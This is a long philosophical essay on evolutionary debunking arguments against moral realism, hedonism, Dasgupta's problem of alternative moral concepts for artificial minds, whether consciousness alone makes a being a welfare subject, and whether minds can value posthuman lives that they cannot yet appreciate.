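Skarsaune also assumes that something is valuable, in his case that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, but he has an ingenious defence. If the assumption is false, we are wrong to think that a headache gives us a reason to take an aspirin, or that surgery is better with an anaesthetic, and much of what we believe about value is false. A realist can admit that we would be badly mistaken in that case, because we would be.

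This answers the charge that realism makes us *probably* wrong, but it gives people who doubt that pleasure is valuable no reason to believe it is. It also covers only the values that come from pleasure and pain. Skarsaune thinks selection has less influence on other values, since people can reject them. For instance, Christian ethics forbids returning evil for evil, and Nietzsche and some of his followers refuse to admire altruism.

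### Whether the argument proves too much

Sidgwick feared that doubts about the origin of our moral faculty would spread to all our faculties. Berker (2014) argues in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that Street's case contains two arguments, and that the more troubling one has little to do with evolution.

Berker thinks realists can answer the argument that really depends on evolution if they distinguish what causes our judgements from what makes something valuable. Street herself uses this distinction to defend her theory. The other argument is about how we can justify relying on our most basic faculties without using those same faculties. Berker calls this one of the hardest problems in philosophy and thinks giving up realism does nothing to solve it.

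Street can explain why selection gave us fairly reliable eyes, since an animal that can't see a predator is likely to get eaten. But we know about predators, and about evolution, partly by using our eyes. If we may rely on eyesight to explain why eyesight is reliable, a realist can ask why we may not rely on the judgement that pain is bad to explain why such judgements are reliable. One difference is that we can discover by looking that our eyes deceive us, while it is less clear what would count as discovering that pain is not bad.

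Street thinks her dilemma can also be extended to reasons for belief, though she doesn't pursue this. If it can, even the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations holds only because of our attitudes. The contrarian at the barrel, which took every red ball as a sign that white was due, might then have no reason to accept her case against the tracking account. Her argument could still be a good one for us, but it would be another that doesn't work on every possible mind.

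### The view from inside

Hedonists reply instead that we know directly, by experiencing them, that pleasure is good and pain is bad, so it doesn't matter how selection has shaped the rest of our values.

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu argues that pleasure is probably the only good thing, because the belief that it is good has a more reliable source than other moral beliefs. That source is *phenomenal introspection*, or attending to what an experience is like. Introspection reliably tells us that experiences of sound have volume, and he thinks it tells us in the same way that pleasure is good. He compares himself to Galileo, who had reason to trust his telescope about Jupiter's moons because it was accurate about distant things on Earth. He considers other sources of moral belief unreliable. People in different ages have disagreed even about whether genocide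 is permissible, so whatever produced their beliefs must have produced many false ones. He also doubts these sources because evolution selects for having offspring, not for having accurate moral beliefs.

If he is right, judging a very different mind becomes simpler. It may be hard to find out whether a strange creature feels pleasure, but if it does, its pleasure is good, just as any experience of sound it has will have a volume.

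Introspection most clearly reveals that pleasure *feels* good. Whether it *is* good, so that others have a reason to bring it about, seems to be a further question. Sinhababu answers that goodness and pleasure are the same thing, as water and H₂O are, and that this is the simplest theory. But nobody can learn that water is H₂O by tasting it, and if goodness is pleasure, we can't learn that by introspection alone. We also need the argument from simplicity. Other realists believe that value is a further property, distinct from pleasure and everything else in nature. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that direct acquaintance with a pleasure gives us no access to this property.

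Sinhababu's second argument is explicitly about all possible minds. *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* defines the good as whatever *should* please every possible being that has pleasant or unpleasant feelings and takes them to represent objective reality. Sinhababu thinks feelings should be accurate, as sight should. If aliens see lemons as purple, their experience can be as accurate as ours, because colour experience may represent different things in different species. But if aliens say famine is good, we disagree with them. He concludes that the standard of accuracy for moral feelings must be the same for everyone. The only natural standard he finds that meets this requirement is resemblance, by which a portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter. A pleasant feeling such as hope resembles pleasure, so pleasure is what everyone should hope for.

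Feelings probably don't represent things by resembling them, as portraits do. Someone who dreads a gas that kills painlessly seems to be right about the gas, although nothing about it resembles dread. A hedonist can say that the gas is bad because it would end her pleasures, but missing pleasures don't resemble dread either. The definition also leaves out beings that feel neither pleasure nor displeasure, so a Vulcan couldn't use it to learn why pleasure is good.

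### Does pain escape the dilemma?

Street expected realists to appeal to pain, and she discusses only the claim that seems hardest to deny, that pain is bad for the person in pain. She asks the realist whether a sensation has to bother someone to count as pain.

Suppose instead that pain doesn't have to include minding it. A patient with a broken leg could then feel pain without minding it, as people with pain asymbolia do. Street also imagines a drug that makes him enjoy the pain. He still has a reason to let his leg heal, because he wants to walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself is bad for him. A realist who still calls the sensation bad faces the Darwinian dilemma again, since selection would have made nearly all of us object to the sensations of breaking bones whether or not they were bad.

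Suppose instead that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it is unreflectively against it. The sensation would then be a pain only because of that attitude, just as Romeo is Juliet's beloved only because she loves him. Its badness would therefore depend on an evaluative attitude, which is what Street set out to show.

Skarsaune replies that Street treats four states as one: disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to stop it, thinking one has a reason to stop it, and thinking it is bad. Animals without concepts can be in pain, so pain can't require the last two. It may well require dislike, but realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never claimed that a pain would be bad for someone who didn't mind it. Skarsaune would define realism as the view that truths about value are independent of what we *believe* or *judge*. On this definition, someone who judges that her own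 pain isn't bad is usually mistaken.

Sinhababu (2024) notes in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* that experiences are subjective in the sense that they are inside a mind, but there can still be objective facts about them. Berker adds that if pleasures and pains count as evaluative attitudes, Street's argument affects almost no naturalists. Naturalists hold that truths about value rest on natural facts, and nearly all of them base value only on desires and experiences.

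To see the remaining disagreement, imagine an ascetic who hates the cold of her cell but judges, after all the reflection she is capable of, that this gives her no reason to light a fire. Real ascetics are a poor test because they usually think that pain is good for the soul, which is compatible with its being bad in itself. Street describes a theory on which a person's reasons depend on the judgements she would hold after full reflection. On that theory, the imagined ascetic has no reason to warm herself. A hedonist would say that the cold is bad for her whatever she judges.

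The hedonist can therefore still answer Street's treatment of pain, but only with a narrower claim, that if a creature dislikes a sensation, the sensation is bad for it, whatever the creature thinks about value. The claim that we know this directly is harder to defend. The ascetic can tell by introspection that she hates the cold, but not that her hatred counts for more than her considered judgement, and natural selection would have inclined us to think it does even if that were false.

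### Brothers and pebbles

On Street's view, whether the hive-woman has a reason to kill her brother depends on her own attitudes. She can still be wrong, since she may believe the colony is short of food when its stores are full, or her judgement that she should kill him may conflict with other things she values more. But if her judgement survives all the reflection she could give it, there is no further standard by which she is mistaken. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes, and value appeared only when living things began to value things.

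So our own wiring doesn't much hinder us in judging what is good for a very different creature. We need to find out what the creature values and what it would value after reflection, which is a question about its psychology. What *we* have reason to do is a separate question. If we still care about the brother after reflecting, we have a reason to protect him, and his sister may have a reason to stop us, without either side necessarily being mistaken.

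A realist thinks that there is one truth about whether the hive-woman ought to kill her brother. She may have missed it, and so may we. Suppose that a hundred species had formed a hundred incompatible views about the treatment of brothers, all under the same kind of selection. At most one species could be right, and we couldn't be confident that it was ours unless we had evidence that the others lacked. Nobody knows how many views selection would produce, and counting possible species is no easier than counting possible minds. Still, realism gives us a reason to care what other minds conclude. If many differently wired species independently came to think that pain was bad, a realist could take some comfort from it, provided that selection wouldn't have led them all to think so whether or not it was true.

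Yudkowsky accepts that our values have a contingent cause but denies that this makes them arbitrary. In one of his stories, an alien species cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, such as 7 or 13 but not 8, though the aliens have never worked out this rule. A heap of 91 might look correct to them until somebody divided it into seven heaps of 13.

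When the pebble-sorters call a heap correct, they are making a true or false claim that we can check, and it doesn't contradict our claim that saving a child is good. In Yudkowsky's view, our word "good" refers to a fixed standard, just as their word "correct" refers to primeness. Our standard includes happiness, freedom, fairness and much else that we would care about on reflection, and we can apply it to any mind. If the pebble-sorters levelled a city to get stones for a heap of 13, that would be bad, even if no argument could ever make them care.

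Evolution explains why we use this standard, but not why killing a child fails to meet it, just as the pebble-sorters' history doesn't explain why 13 is prime. If a pill made us all want to kill, killing would still be bad, but we would no longer care that it was.

Street classes views with this structure as antirealist. She imagines two communities whose different attitudes make their words for "good" refer to different natural facts. Each can truly say that what it calls good is good, but no standard independent of both settles whose sense of the word is better. Sinhababu's famine example raises a difficulty here, because when aliens praise famine, we seem to disagree with them and not merely to use a different word. Yudkowsky can reply that the conflict is real but is about what to do. The aliens want the famine, we want to prevent it, and learning more about famine need not change their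 minds.

Yudkowsky also disagrees with Street about what makes a correct heap good. On Street's view, the heap is good for the pebble-sorter who built it because the pebble-sorter values it. Yudkowsky thinks it is good only if it meets our standard, which it may do a little if we care whether other creatures get what they want. The pebble-sorters would likewise judge our hospitals by their own standard for heaps of pebbles.

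## Are our concepts of value fit for very different minds?

When a pebble-sorter calls a heap correct and we call a hospital good, both claims can be true, because the two words are about different things. A harder case would be a community that used its moral words as we use ours, to decide whom to protect, but applied them to different beings. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta thinks artificial minds could put us in this position. He argues that people formed the concept of moral status by dealing with humans, dogs and deer, and that it may not suit a being of another kind.

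His example is Hal, an artificial mind that could run thousands of bodies at once. With Hal, somebody would have to decide whether moral status belongs to the body, the life or the stream of experience. Nobody has had to decide this for a deer, because a deer has one body and one life, which ends when the body dies. Suppose a fire threatens a warehouse that holds 3,000 of Hal's bodies and the house next door, where one human is trapped, and the fire crew can save only one building. If each body counts as an individual, 3,000 lives are at stake in the warehouse. If Hal counts once and would die in the fire, one life is at stake in each building. If Hal would carry on elsewhere, perhaps saving the warehouse would save only equipment.

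More facts about Hal would help, such as whether the bodies can feel pain separately and whether each has memories that the others lack. But the crew could know all this and still not know whether to count Hal as one individual or several. If moral status requires only the ability to feel, then knowing whether Hal feels would tell the crew whether Hal matters, but not whether the loss of one body is more like a death or a haircut.

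### Moral status and shmoral status

If a concept doesn't settle Hal's case, we can extend or repair it. In Dasgupta's more troubling example, our concept clearly settles the case, but another community's concept settles it differently. Humans define "moral status" to apply to sentient beings based on carbon, while silicon minds define a similar term, "shmoral status", to apply to sentient beings based on silicon.

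Suppose a storm leaves only enough electricity for either a hospital or the computers that run the silicon minds. The humans say the patients have moral status and the silicon minds don't. The silicon minds say they have shmoral status and the patients don't. Given the definitions, both groups are right. They can agree on every fact about the patients, the computers and the meanings of both terms, and still disagree about where to send the electricity.

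Asking which kind of status gives us a *reason* to act doesn't settle the matter, because "reason" can have a counterpart too. Suppose humans use the word for considerations that favour protecting carbon-based beings, and silicon minds use "shmeason" for considerations that favour protecting silicon-based ones. Then the humans have a reason to power the hospital and the silicon minds have a shmeason to power the computers. Both statements are again true, so they don't resolve the dispute over the electricity. Asking what anyone *ought* to do, or which concept is *better*, leads to "shmought" and "shmetter", and the problem recurs for any word that could settle the dispute, since each either belongs to one side or has a counterpart on the other.

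Few people would accept the human definition in this story. Someone who says that dogs have moral status doesn't mean that dogs contain carbon, and she can sensibly wonder whether a silicon mind has moral status too, which she couldn't do if the word excluded silicon by definition. This is a fair objection to the example, but the problem doesn't depend on carbon. Our use of the word might tie it to some other feature that humans, dogs and deer share, such as a certain kind of pain, and the silicon minds could tie theirs to a feature of their own. To avoid the problem, one would have to show that our word and theirs are about the same thing.

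### Ardent realism

Realism about value, as defined so far, doesn't imply that either the humans or the silicon minds are mistaken. Once the two communities have fixed what their words mean, "Hal has no moral status" is true whatever anyone feels about Hal, because its truth depends on what Hal is made of. "The patients have no shmoral status" is true in the same way. A realist who thinks one side is mistaken needs a stronger claim.

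In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund uses the name *ardent realism* for the stronger view that reality itself favours some ways of valuing and acting over others. An ardent realist thinks that even if the humans are right by the human standard, there is a further fact about which standard to live by, and that a community could apply its own standard perfectly and still be living by the wrong one.

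Eklund asks what would have to be true for ardent realism to hold. Alternative normative concepts like "shmoral status" are the main threat to that view, partly because they make it hard for the ardent realist to say what she believes. If she says that the humans use the concept they *ought* to use, the silicon minds can agree and add that they use the one they shmought to use. She wants to ask a question that is independent of both vocabularies, but she has to use some vocabulary to ask it.

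One way out would be a theory on which what people use a moral word for determines what it refers to. The word "and" may work like this. If people in another community infer "it is raining and it is cold" from its two halves, and infer each half from the whole, then their word means what "and" means. Suppose likewise that any word people use to settle whom to protect refers to the same property. Then "moral status" and "shmoral status" couldn't apply to different beings, and at least one community would be wrong about who has the property. This fits the fact that the humans and the silicon minds seem to contradict each other. But the rules for "and" fix its meaning because only one way of combining truth and falsity makes those inferences valid. It is much less clear what would make a word used to settle whom to protect refer to one particular property of sentient beings.

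Another suggestion is that some properties are more fundamental than others, as mass is more fundamental than being within a mile of Paris, and that our moral concepts fit a fundamental one. That might explain why scientists should study the property, but not why the silicon minds should send electricity to a hospital.

Dasgupta distinguishes a *parochial* ethics, whose standards are made for one kind of being in its own circumstances, from a *cosmopolitan* ethics, whose standards would hold for minds of every kind. Our own standards were made for life among humans, dogs and deer. If ardent realism is true, there is a cosmopolitan ethics to discover, and ours might be a rough draft of it. Dasgupta concludes instead that we must choose which concept to use for beings like Hal, and that nothing outside us settles the choice. No amount of investigation would therefore reveal that Hal had moral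 status all along.

### Choosing with the concepts we have

Choosing a concept requires some idea of what makes one concept better than another. If we ask which concept of moral status we *ought* to adopt, "ought" is itself one of our present concepts, and people formed it in the same narrow conditions. The choice therefore seems biased from the start. Humans and silicon minds will each pick a concept that does well by their own standards, and each will believe their inquiry was open-minded.

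A defender of Dasgupta could reply that nobody can choose in any other way, and that starting from our present concepts doesn't mean ending with them. Mathematicians once used "number" only for quantities one could count or measure. They later included negative numbers, and then the square roots of negative numbers, because this served aims they already had, such as solving more equations. The old concept didn't settle whether to include them. Humans could revise "moral status" in a similar way. For example, a person who dislikes arbitrary distinctions could apply that human standard to the difference between carbon and silicon, decide that it is arbitrary, and give up a human definition of moral status that relies on it.

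That reply shows that the choice need not be trivial or selfish, but not that humans and silicon minds would end up with the same concept. A dislike of arbitrary distinctions helps only if both sides agree which distinctions are arbitrary, and mathematicians had the advantage of wanting to solve the same equations. Sharing an electricity supply might give the two communities a common aim, because each would lose by fighting over it. But an agreement reached for that reason would reflect each side's bargaining power, and a third kind of mind with none might get nothing from it.

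Dasgupta's conclusion is close to Street's, since neither thinks that value exists independently of those who value. Street asks how natural selection could have led us to independent truths about value. But Dasgupta's problem would remain whatever the origin of our values, because it depends only on there being other concepts that could play the same role as our concepts of value.

An ardent realist might answer that the example is unfair because it uses carbon, a feature nobody thinks important. Consciousness is a better candidate for an objectively significant property. Whether a being feels anything seems to be a deep fact about it, and the human and the silicon mind might each come to see that this is what matters in the other.

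### Alien subjects

In *Alien subjectivity and the importance of consciousness*, Geoffrey Lee (2018) argues that if a common form of materialism is true, consciousness is less special than that. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Consciousness is nothing over and above some physical or functional property of our brains.
2. An alien could lack that property and have a different one that plays a comparable part in its life.
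3. Nothing in nature makes the line between beings with our property and beings without it deeper than the corresponding line for the alien's property.
4. So consciousness is not uniquely important.

Geoffrey Lee uses the name *deflationary pluralism* for the view that no single deep distinction separates conscious beings from everything else, and that consciousness is one member of a family of properties. He thinks some materialists, including Ned Block, may have to accept a humbler view of consciousness than they expected.

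Suppose, for example, that consciousness is a particular way of making information available to many parts of a brain at once. An alien's brain instead passes information round a ring of parts, each of which changes it before passing it on. When a rock crushes the alien's limb, information about the damage travels round the ring. The alien drops what it was doing, guards the limb, begs for help and dreads the place for years afterwards. On this account of consciousness, the alien is not conscious, but its inner state matters to the rest of its life about as much as pain does to ours. If someone says that our pain calls for help and the alien's state doesn't, the alien can ask why the way a brain passes information round should matter so much.

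A materialist could avoid this by defining consciousness more broadly, as whatever plays that part in a creature's life. The alien would then be conscious. But a still stranger creature could fall just outside the broader definition. Any definition the materialist chooses will narrowly exclude some creatures, unless there happen to be none close to its boundary.

Such a gap may occur at one of the breaks Sloman described in the space of possible minds. But he thought there were many breaks and that they need not coincide, which is roughly what a deflationary pluralist would expect.

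Someone could also accept the premises and keep a special concern for consciousness. Humans might care most about consciousness simply because it is theirs, just as a mother can love her child without physics singling the child out. This is a parochial ethics in Dasgupta's sense. Someone who holds it can no longer claim that the alien would be making a mistake if it cared most about its own inner state and let us suffer. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject one of the premises.

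Some philosophers reject the claim that consciousness is a physical or functional property of the brain. They think it obvious that consciousness has a unique importance, and they argue that no physical or functional property could have that kind of importance. On their view, there is a further fact about whether the alien feels anything, as Nagel thought there was about the bat. If the alien feels nothing, it really does lack something, even if it begs.

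But the alien could make the same argument. It would be sure that its own inner state was uniquely important, and would conclude that no process in a ring could account for that importance. A defender of consciousness and the alien could each claim to be directly aware of what they are talking about, and say that the other only seems to be. So the conviction that consciousness is uniquely important is weaker evidence than it feels, since a being without consciousness could have a matching conviction about something else.

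Geoffrey Lee's conclusion doesn't require us to care less about anyone. A person who learns that the alien's state is on a par with pain could decide to help the alien as she would help a human. She could also wonder why she had cared about pain so much, but the conclusion is only that another state can be on a par with pain, not that pain is unimportant.

### Counterparts on Earth

A similar problem may already arise for real animals. Birch (2022) starts from the view that the interests of a being that consciously experiences their frustration deserve more priority than those of a being that behaves the same way but isn't conscious. He then asks what follows if *type-B materialism* is true. On that view, consciousness is identical to some physical property, but, as with water and H₂O, we can't learn this just by thinking about the concept of consciousness.

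It is hard to say which physical property "phenomenal consciousness" refers to. When a woman attends to her toothache and thinks "*this* is what I mean by consciousness", her brain has more than one property that could fit. One is a property of its nerve cells that is distinctive of mammals. Another is a high-level functional property, which concerns how the brain's processes are organised and is much more widely shared. People have both properties whenever they are conscious, so nothing they have said or thought distinguishes the two. Birch finds it hard to avoid concluding that the term's reference is radically indeterminate between them.

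This makes no difference for a human or a dog, since each has both properties. An octopus lacks the mammalian property but may well have the functional one. So there might be no definite answer to whether the octopus with the untreated wound is conscious of it. More research on octopuses wouldn't settle the question, because the indeterminacy comes from our concept of consciousness. If consciousness is what gives the wound its moral priority, that priority would be unsettled too.

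Geoffrey Lee's problem is different, because it would remain even if our word picked out exactly one property. A neighbouring property might be just as important. But a materialist who accepts either argument ends up in the position Dasgupta predicted. She could know everything about how the creature works and still have to decide which of two properties to care about. In the case of the octopus, many people would choose the wider property without hesitation, but their reason can't be that science has shown it to be consciousness.

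### Is it a prejudice to care only about the conscious?

The alien's complaint resembles a familiar one about humans and other animals. Peter Singer argues that equal interests matter equally, so it is a prejudice to count a human's pain for more than an octopus's equally bad pain. Shelly Kagan replied that if favouring humans is a prejudice, so is counting only the interests of sentient beings, as Singer does.

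Andrew Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, replies that the two cases differ. In his sense, a being has an interest if something can raise or lower its welfare. Nearly everyone agrees that some non-humans have interests, because an octopus or an ostrich can plainly be better or worse off. People don't agree in this way about any being that isn't conscious. A few think that plants or corporations have interests, but most don't, and philosophers have argued that desire, knowledge and friendship all require consciousness.

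A person who favours humans admits that the octopus has an interest but counts it for less. A person who cares only about conscious beings thinks nothing else has interests, so she need not discount anyone's and can accept Singer's principle without exception. Andrew Lee considers an opponent who copies this move by claiming that *only humans* have interests. Lee answers that this opponent has much more to explain, because he must deny that a dog can be harmed.

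This is a good answer to Kagan. It shows that one can't refute the view that consciousness matters simply by copying the argument against speciesism, and Andrew Lee is careful to leave open whether the view is true. But it helps little with the alien, because the asymmetry depends on what is *clear*, which for Andrew Lee means roughly what nearly everyone accepts and the philosophical literature widely supports. Everyone who wrote that literature is conscious, and the unconscious things they had in mind were mostly plants, cars and companies, none of which has anything like the alien's ring.

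Alien philosophers could run the same survey on their own planet. They would find general agreement that other species with rings have interests, but no agreement about any being without a ring, including humans. They could then claim that caring only about beings with rings is not a prejudice. The difference in agreement is real in both surveys, but it reflects which beings each group is used to thinking about.

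### What makes a being a subject

In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Andrew Lee argues that to be a welfare subject *just is* to be conscious, a claim he had previously left open. He includes any being with the capacity for consciousness, so a person in dreamless sleep is still a welfare subject.

Andrew Lee thinks that only the claim that consciousness *makes* something a welfare subject explains why people care so much whether an insect or a machine is conscious. The claim that welfare requires consciousness isn't enough, because every welfare subject we know of is also made of atoms, and nobody thinks that being made of atoms matters morally. The claim that consciousness guarantees welfare isn't enough either, because being an exact copy of Lee also guarantees welfare and has no special importance.

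He also appeals to how natural certain questions sound. It makes sense to ask whether a dog has a life worth living, but it is odd to ask this about a houseplant, or to ask whether you are doing better than McDonald's or how desirable it would be to be in ChatGPT's position. When people die, they lose the capacity for consciousness and stop being better or worse off, as one would expect if the two go together. This holds even on the view that a dead person still exists as a corpse.

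Andrew Lee thinks someone who accepts the theory could consistently believe that a thermostat has desires, that satisfied desires are the only thing that makes a life better, and that the thermostat still gets no benefit from the right temperature because it isn't conscious. He doesn't hold this view himself, but he compares it to mass and weight. An object's mass determines its weight, but it weighs nothing where there is no gravity.

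The theory has a strange consequence, which Andrew Lee accepts. He imagines Zero, a being that can only ever experience grey, neither likes nor dislikes it, and has no desires or knowledge. Zero is conscious, so the theory counts it as a welfare subject, though nothing can ever be good or bad for it. Many people would say that such a being has no welfare. Lee says that its welfare is always zero, just as a photon's electric charge is always zero. He distinguishes this from having no level of welfare, as we distinguish having zero charge from being the kind of thing that charge doesn't apply to. He says that a similar reply is open to *panpsychists*, who think that consciousness is everywhere in nature. An electron might be a welfare subject, but we needn't worry about its suffering if its welfare is always zero.

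None of this was meant as a reply to the alien, and most of it doesn't distinguish consciousness from the alien's ring. When the alien dies, it loses its ring and stops begging for help, so its philosophers could explain death just as well with the ring. The questions that sound odd about McDonald's seem sensible when asked about the alien, such as whether one with a crushed limb is worse off than one that got away. This could be because the alien has welfare, or because we can't picture it begging without picturing it in pain, as with Kagan's robot mother.

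Andrew Lee has a better argument, which is that a theory of welfare should be unified. If conscious beings and beings with rings both have welfare, a theory that merely lists consciousness and rings, without explaining what they have in common, is unsatisfying. A pluralist would answer that both play the same role in a creature's life. But then that role, rather than consciousness, makes something a welfare subject, and the pluralist has to describe it in a way that includes the alien and excludes Samsung. No such description is accepted by everyone, and one that mentions only what a state does may also include the zombies that many philosophers want to exclude.

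The idea behind Andrew Lee's theory, which he calls speculative, is that consciousness and welfare both concern how things are *for* someone. An experience feels some way for a subject, and an event is good or bad for a subject, so perhaps nothing can be good for a being unless it is a subject with a point of view. This is more persuasive than any comparison with houseplants. But it is hard to apply to the alien, because Lee treats having a first-person point of view as another way of describing consciousness. If the alien has a point of view, it is conscious, and the example was badly described. If it has none, we need to know what it lacks, given that it seems to itself to be someone things happen to. A dualist can say what is missing, but a materialist can only say that information travels through its brain differently than through ours.

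Andrew Lee thinks his theory is plausible whatever consciousness turns out to be, but Geoffrey Lee thinks that how much consciousness matters depends on what it is. An extreme case favours Geoffrey. *Illusionists* think phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist and our brains only make it seem to. If they are right and only conscious beings have welfare, then nothing has ever been good or bad for anyone, including a child with a burn. Hardly anyone would accept that. An illusionist would more sensibly say that whatever goes on in the burned child's brain is bad for her, even though it isn't what we took it to be. The illusionist would then have to decide whether what goes on in the alien's ring is similar enough to be bad for the alien.

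## Can a mind value ways of living that it cannot yet appreciate?

The alien with the ring guards its crushed limb and begs for help, so a human can see what is going badly for it. It may be much harder to see what is going well. Suppose the alien spends its life making sculptures out of magnetic fields, which no human can sense, and other aliens travel for years to visit them. A human who finds nothing worthwhile in this life may be right, or her judgment may reflect only her own tastes.

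### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill thought that people with enough experience could settle such questions. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If they prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, then it is superior in quality, and quantity hardly matters. If they disagree, the majority decides.

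Utilitarianism holds that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness. Mill was defending it against the charge that it is a doctrine for pigs. He claimed that people who know both higher and lower pleasures prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, and that hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in exchange for all the pleasures the animal can have. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side.

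Mill required his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and the obvious objection is that nobody has been both a pig and Socrates. Socrates has eaten and slept in the sun, but with a human brain. He can imagine only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a pig, just as Nagel could imagine only what it would be like for himself to behave like a bat. Socrates may not be able to appreciate the fool's life either, because a man who longs to understand the world may never have felt the contentment of someone who doesn't. He may therefore be no better qualified than the fool to compare their lives.

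Mill also had to explain why many people who love poetry and ideas when they are young sink into idleness later. He believed that they had already lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he compared to "a very tender plant". That may be true of some of them, but this explanation lets Mill dismiss any judge who prefers lower pleasures. The same reasoning could be used to dismiss Socrates' preference for philosophy, on the grounds that he has lost the capacity to enjoy what a pig enjoys.

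### The third state

Peter Singer replaced Socrates with an imaginary judge who really has lived both lives. He imagines that he can turn himself into a horse, and that while he is a horse he has all and only the experiences of a horse. He can also enter a third state, neither horse nor human, in which he remembers exactly what both were like. In that state he gets the chance of another life, as a horse or as a human, each about as good as such a life can reasonably be expected to be. (The economist John Harsanyi also used imagined choices between being one individual and being another.)

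Singer was answering people who say that all lives have equal value because a mouse's pleasures matter as much to the mouse as philosophy does to a philosopher. If the choice from the third state makes sense, then one kind of life can be better than another, regardless of which one the judge would choose. Singer expects the judge to prefer lives with more self-awareness, more rationality and a wider range of experiences. He admits that some comparisons may be too difficult, such as whether it would be better to be a fish or a snake.

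But the judge in the third state also has a particular kind of mind, which Singer concedes might be more like a human's than a horse's in self-awareness and rationality. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in his lecture notes *Matters of Life and Death*, thinks this makes the test biased, because a judge who can remember both lives in words and reason about which was preferable has a mind much more like ours than like a horse's. It would not be surprising if such a judge found a horse's life uninteresting.

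This bias is hard to remove, because a mind without memory and foresight couldn't choose between whole lives. But what the judge finds rewarding could vary. If the third state has a human's reasoning but a horse's likes and dislikes, the judge would remember philosophy as years of sitting indoors away from the herd, and galloping as the best thing that ever happened to it. It would presumably choose to be a horse. With a human's likes and dislikes, it would probably choose to be a human, although neither judge lacks any information about either life.

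Singer could tell the judge to ignore what appeals to it now and go by how good each life felt at the time. That would reduce the influence of the judge's current tastes. But its preference would then only reflect which life contained more pleasure, and Mill's higher pleasures would lose their special rank, which came from the judges' preference.

Carruthers gives an example of two competent verdicts that conflict. He imagines workers with electrodes in their brains that stimulate the pleasure centre every time they make a movement in a repetitive job. They work eighteen hours a day, have no other interests and are blissfully happy. If someone released them into ordinary life, they would prefer it, but if someone then wired them up again, they would prefer being wired up, even though they would have experienced both lives each time.

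Most people think it would be wrong to choose the electrodes for a child. Carruthers explains that this is because the workers lack real agency, the power to direct their own lives, and not because of what experienced judges prefer. He allows that Mill's test may work where ignorance is the only obstacle, as when someone has never tried a food, but thinks it is useless where appreciating a new pleasure would require a change of character.

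### Values beyond our reach

Bostrom thinks something can be valuable for us even if we can't appreciate it. In his essay "Transhumanist Values", he argues that the thoughts, feelings and activities available to humans are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophy, and humans may be just as unable to picture the life of a *posthuman*, a being whose capacities greatly exceed any human's. Bostrom thinks it likely that some ways of living beyond our current reach are extremely good, and he wants people to have the opportunity to explore them.

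The unexplored region presumably also contains terrible lives, and we can't infer the proportion of good lives to bad from its size. Bostrom's argument requires only that some of the lives there are very good and that we have a reasonable chance of finding them. He also has to explain why goods we can't understand should matter to us now.

For this he uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. In Lewis's theory, to value a thing is to want to want it. An addict may want a drug but wish that he didn't, so he doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine as fully as possible what the thing is like.

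Bostrom infers that a posthuman way of life could already be a value for us, because we would want to want it if we were fully acquainted with it. We have that disposition now, even if we can never become fully acquainted with such a life. So exploring posthuman life need not mean replacing our values with someone else's.

How well this works depends on how much we may change a person to acquaint her with something. If the brain of the woman who sees no value in the magnetic sculptures has to stay as it is, she can read about them but never sense them, and perhaps they will never move her. Under that restriction, most posthuman goods would not be values for us.

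We could instead imagine her with a magnetic sense and a better memory, but with the same likes and dislikes. Bostrom's argument depends on something like this interpretation, because her reaction would still come from her own dispositions. She might be delighted, or she might sense every detail and still be bored.

For some goods, though, it is hard to separate being acquainted with them from liking them. A woman who could explain every joke but was never amused would know a great deal about humour without knowing what people enjoy in it. To acquaint her with that, we would have to change what pleases her. But if we may change her likes, almost anything can become a value for her, including turning on every radio she sees. We could then no longer use Lewis's theory to find out what our values are, only what someone could make us value.

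Lewis listed "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) takes up the related problem of what to say if people's dispositions don't converge. Perhaps half of all humans would love the sculptures if they were fully acquainted with them, and the other half never would. On a theory like Lewis's, the sculptures might then be a value for some humans and not for others.

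### What humans may refuse

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) says that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that it would be better than being human, and he criticises Bostrom's argument that it would be. The philosopher Nicholas Agar grants that posthuman life might be very good for posthumans but denies that this gives humans a reason to want it.

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which would greatly exceed those levels. His benchmarks include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the long life of Jeanne Calment (1875–1997).

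Agar calls his view *species-relativism*. John Danaher (2011), in *The Species-Relativist Argument*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Humans should do what promotes or honours their values, and should not do what fails to.
2. Experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
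4. So radical enhancement may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

Danaher added the first premise himself, because the argument needs something like it. He points out that the premises show only that enhancement *may* lead to lives without value for us, while the conclusion rules out enhancement altogether. Agar bridges this gap with the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that we should avoid a policy that might have a particularly bad outcome, even if that outcome is unlikely. Danaher replies that the principle is only a template until somebody specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be and what we should do about it. If Bostrom is right, refusing enhancement might also mean losing something extremely valuable, so the same principle could be a reason not to refuse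 it.

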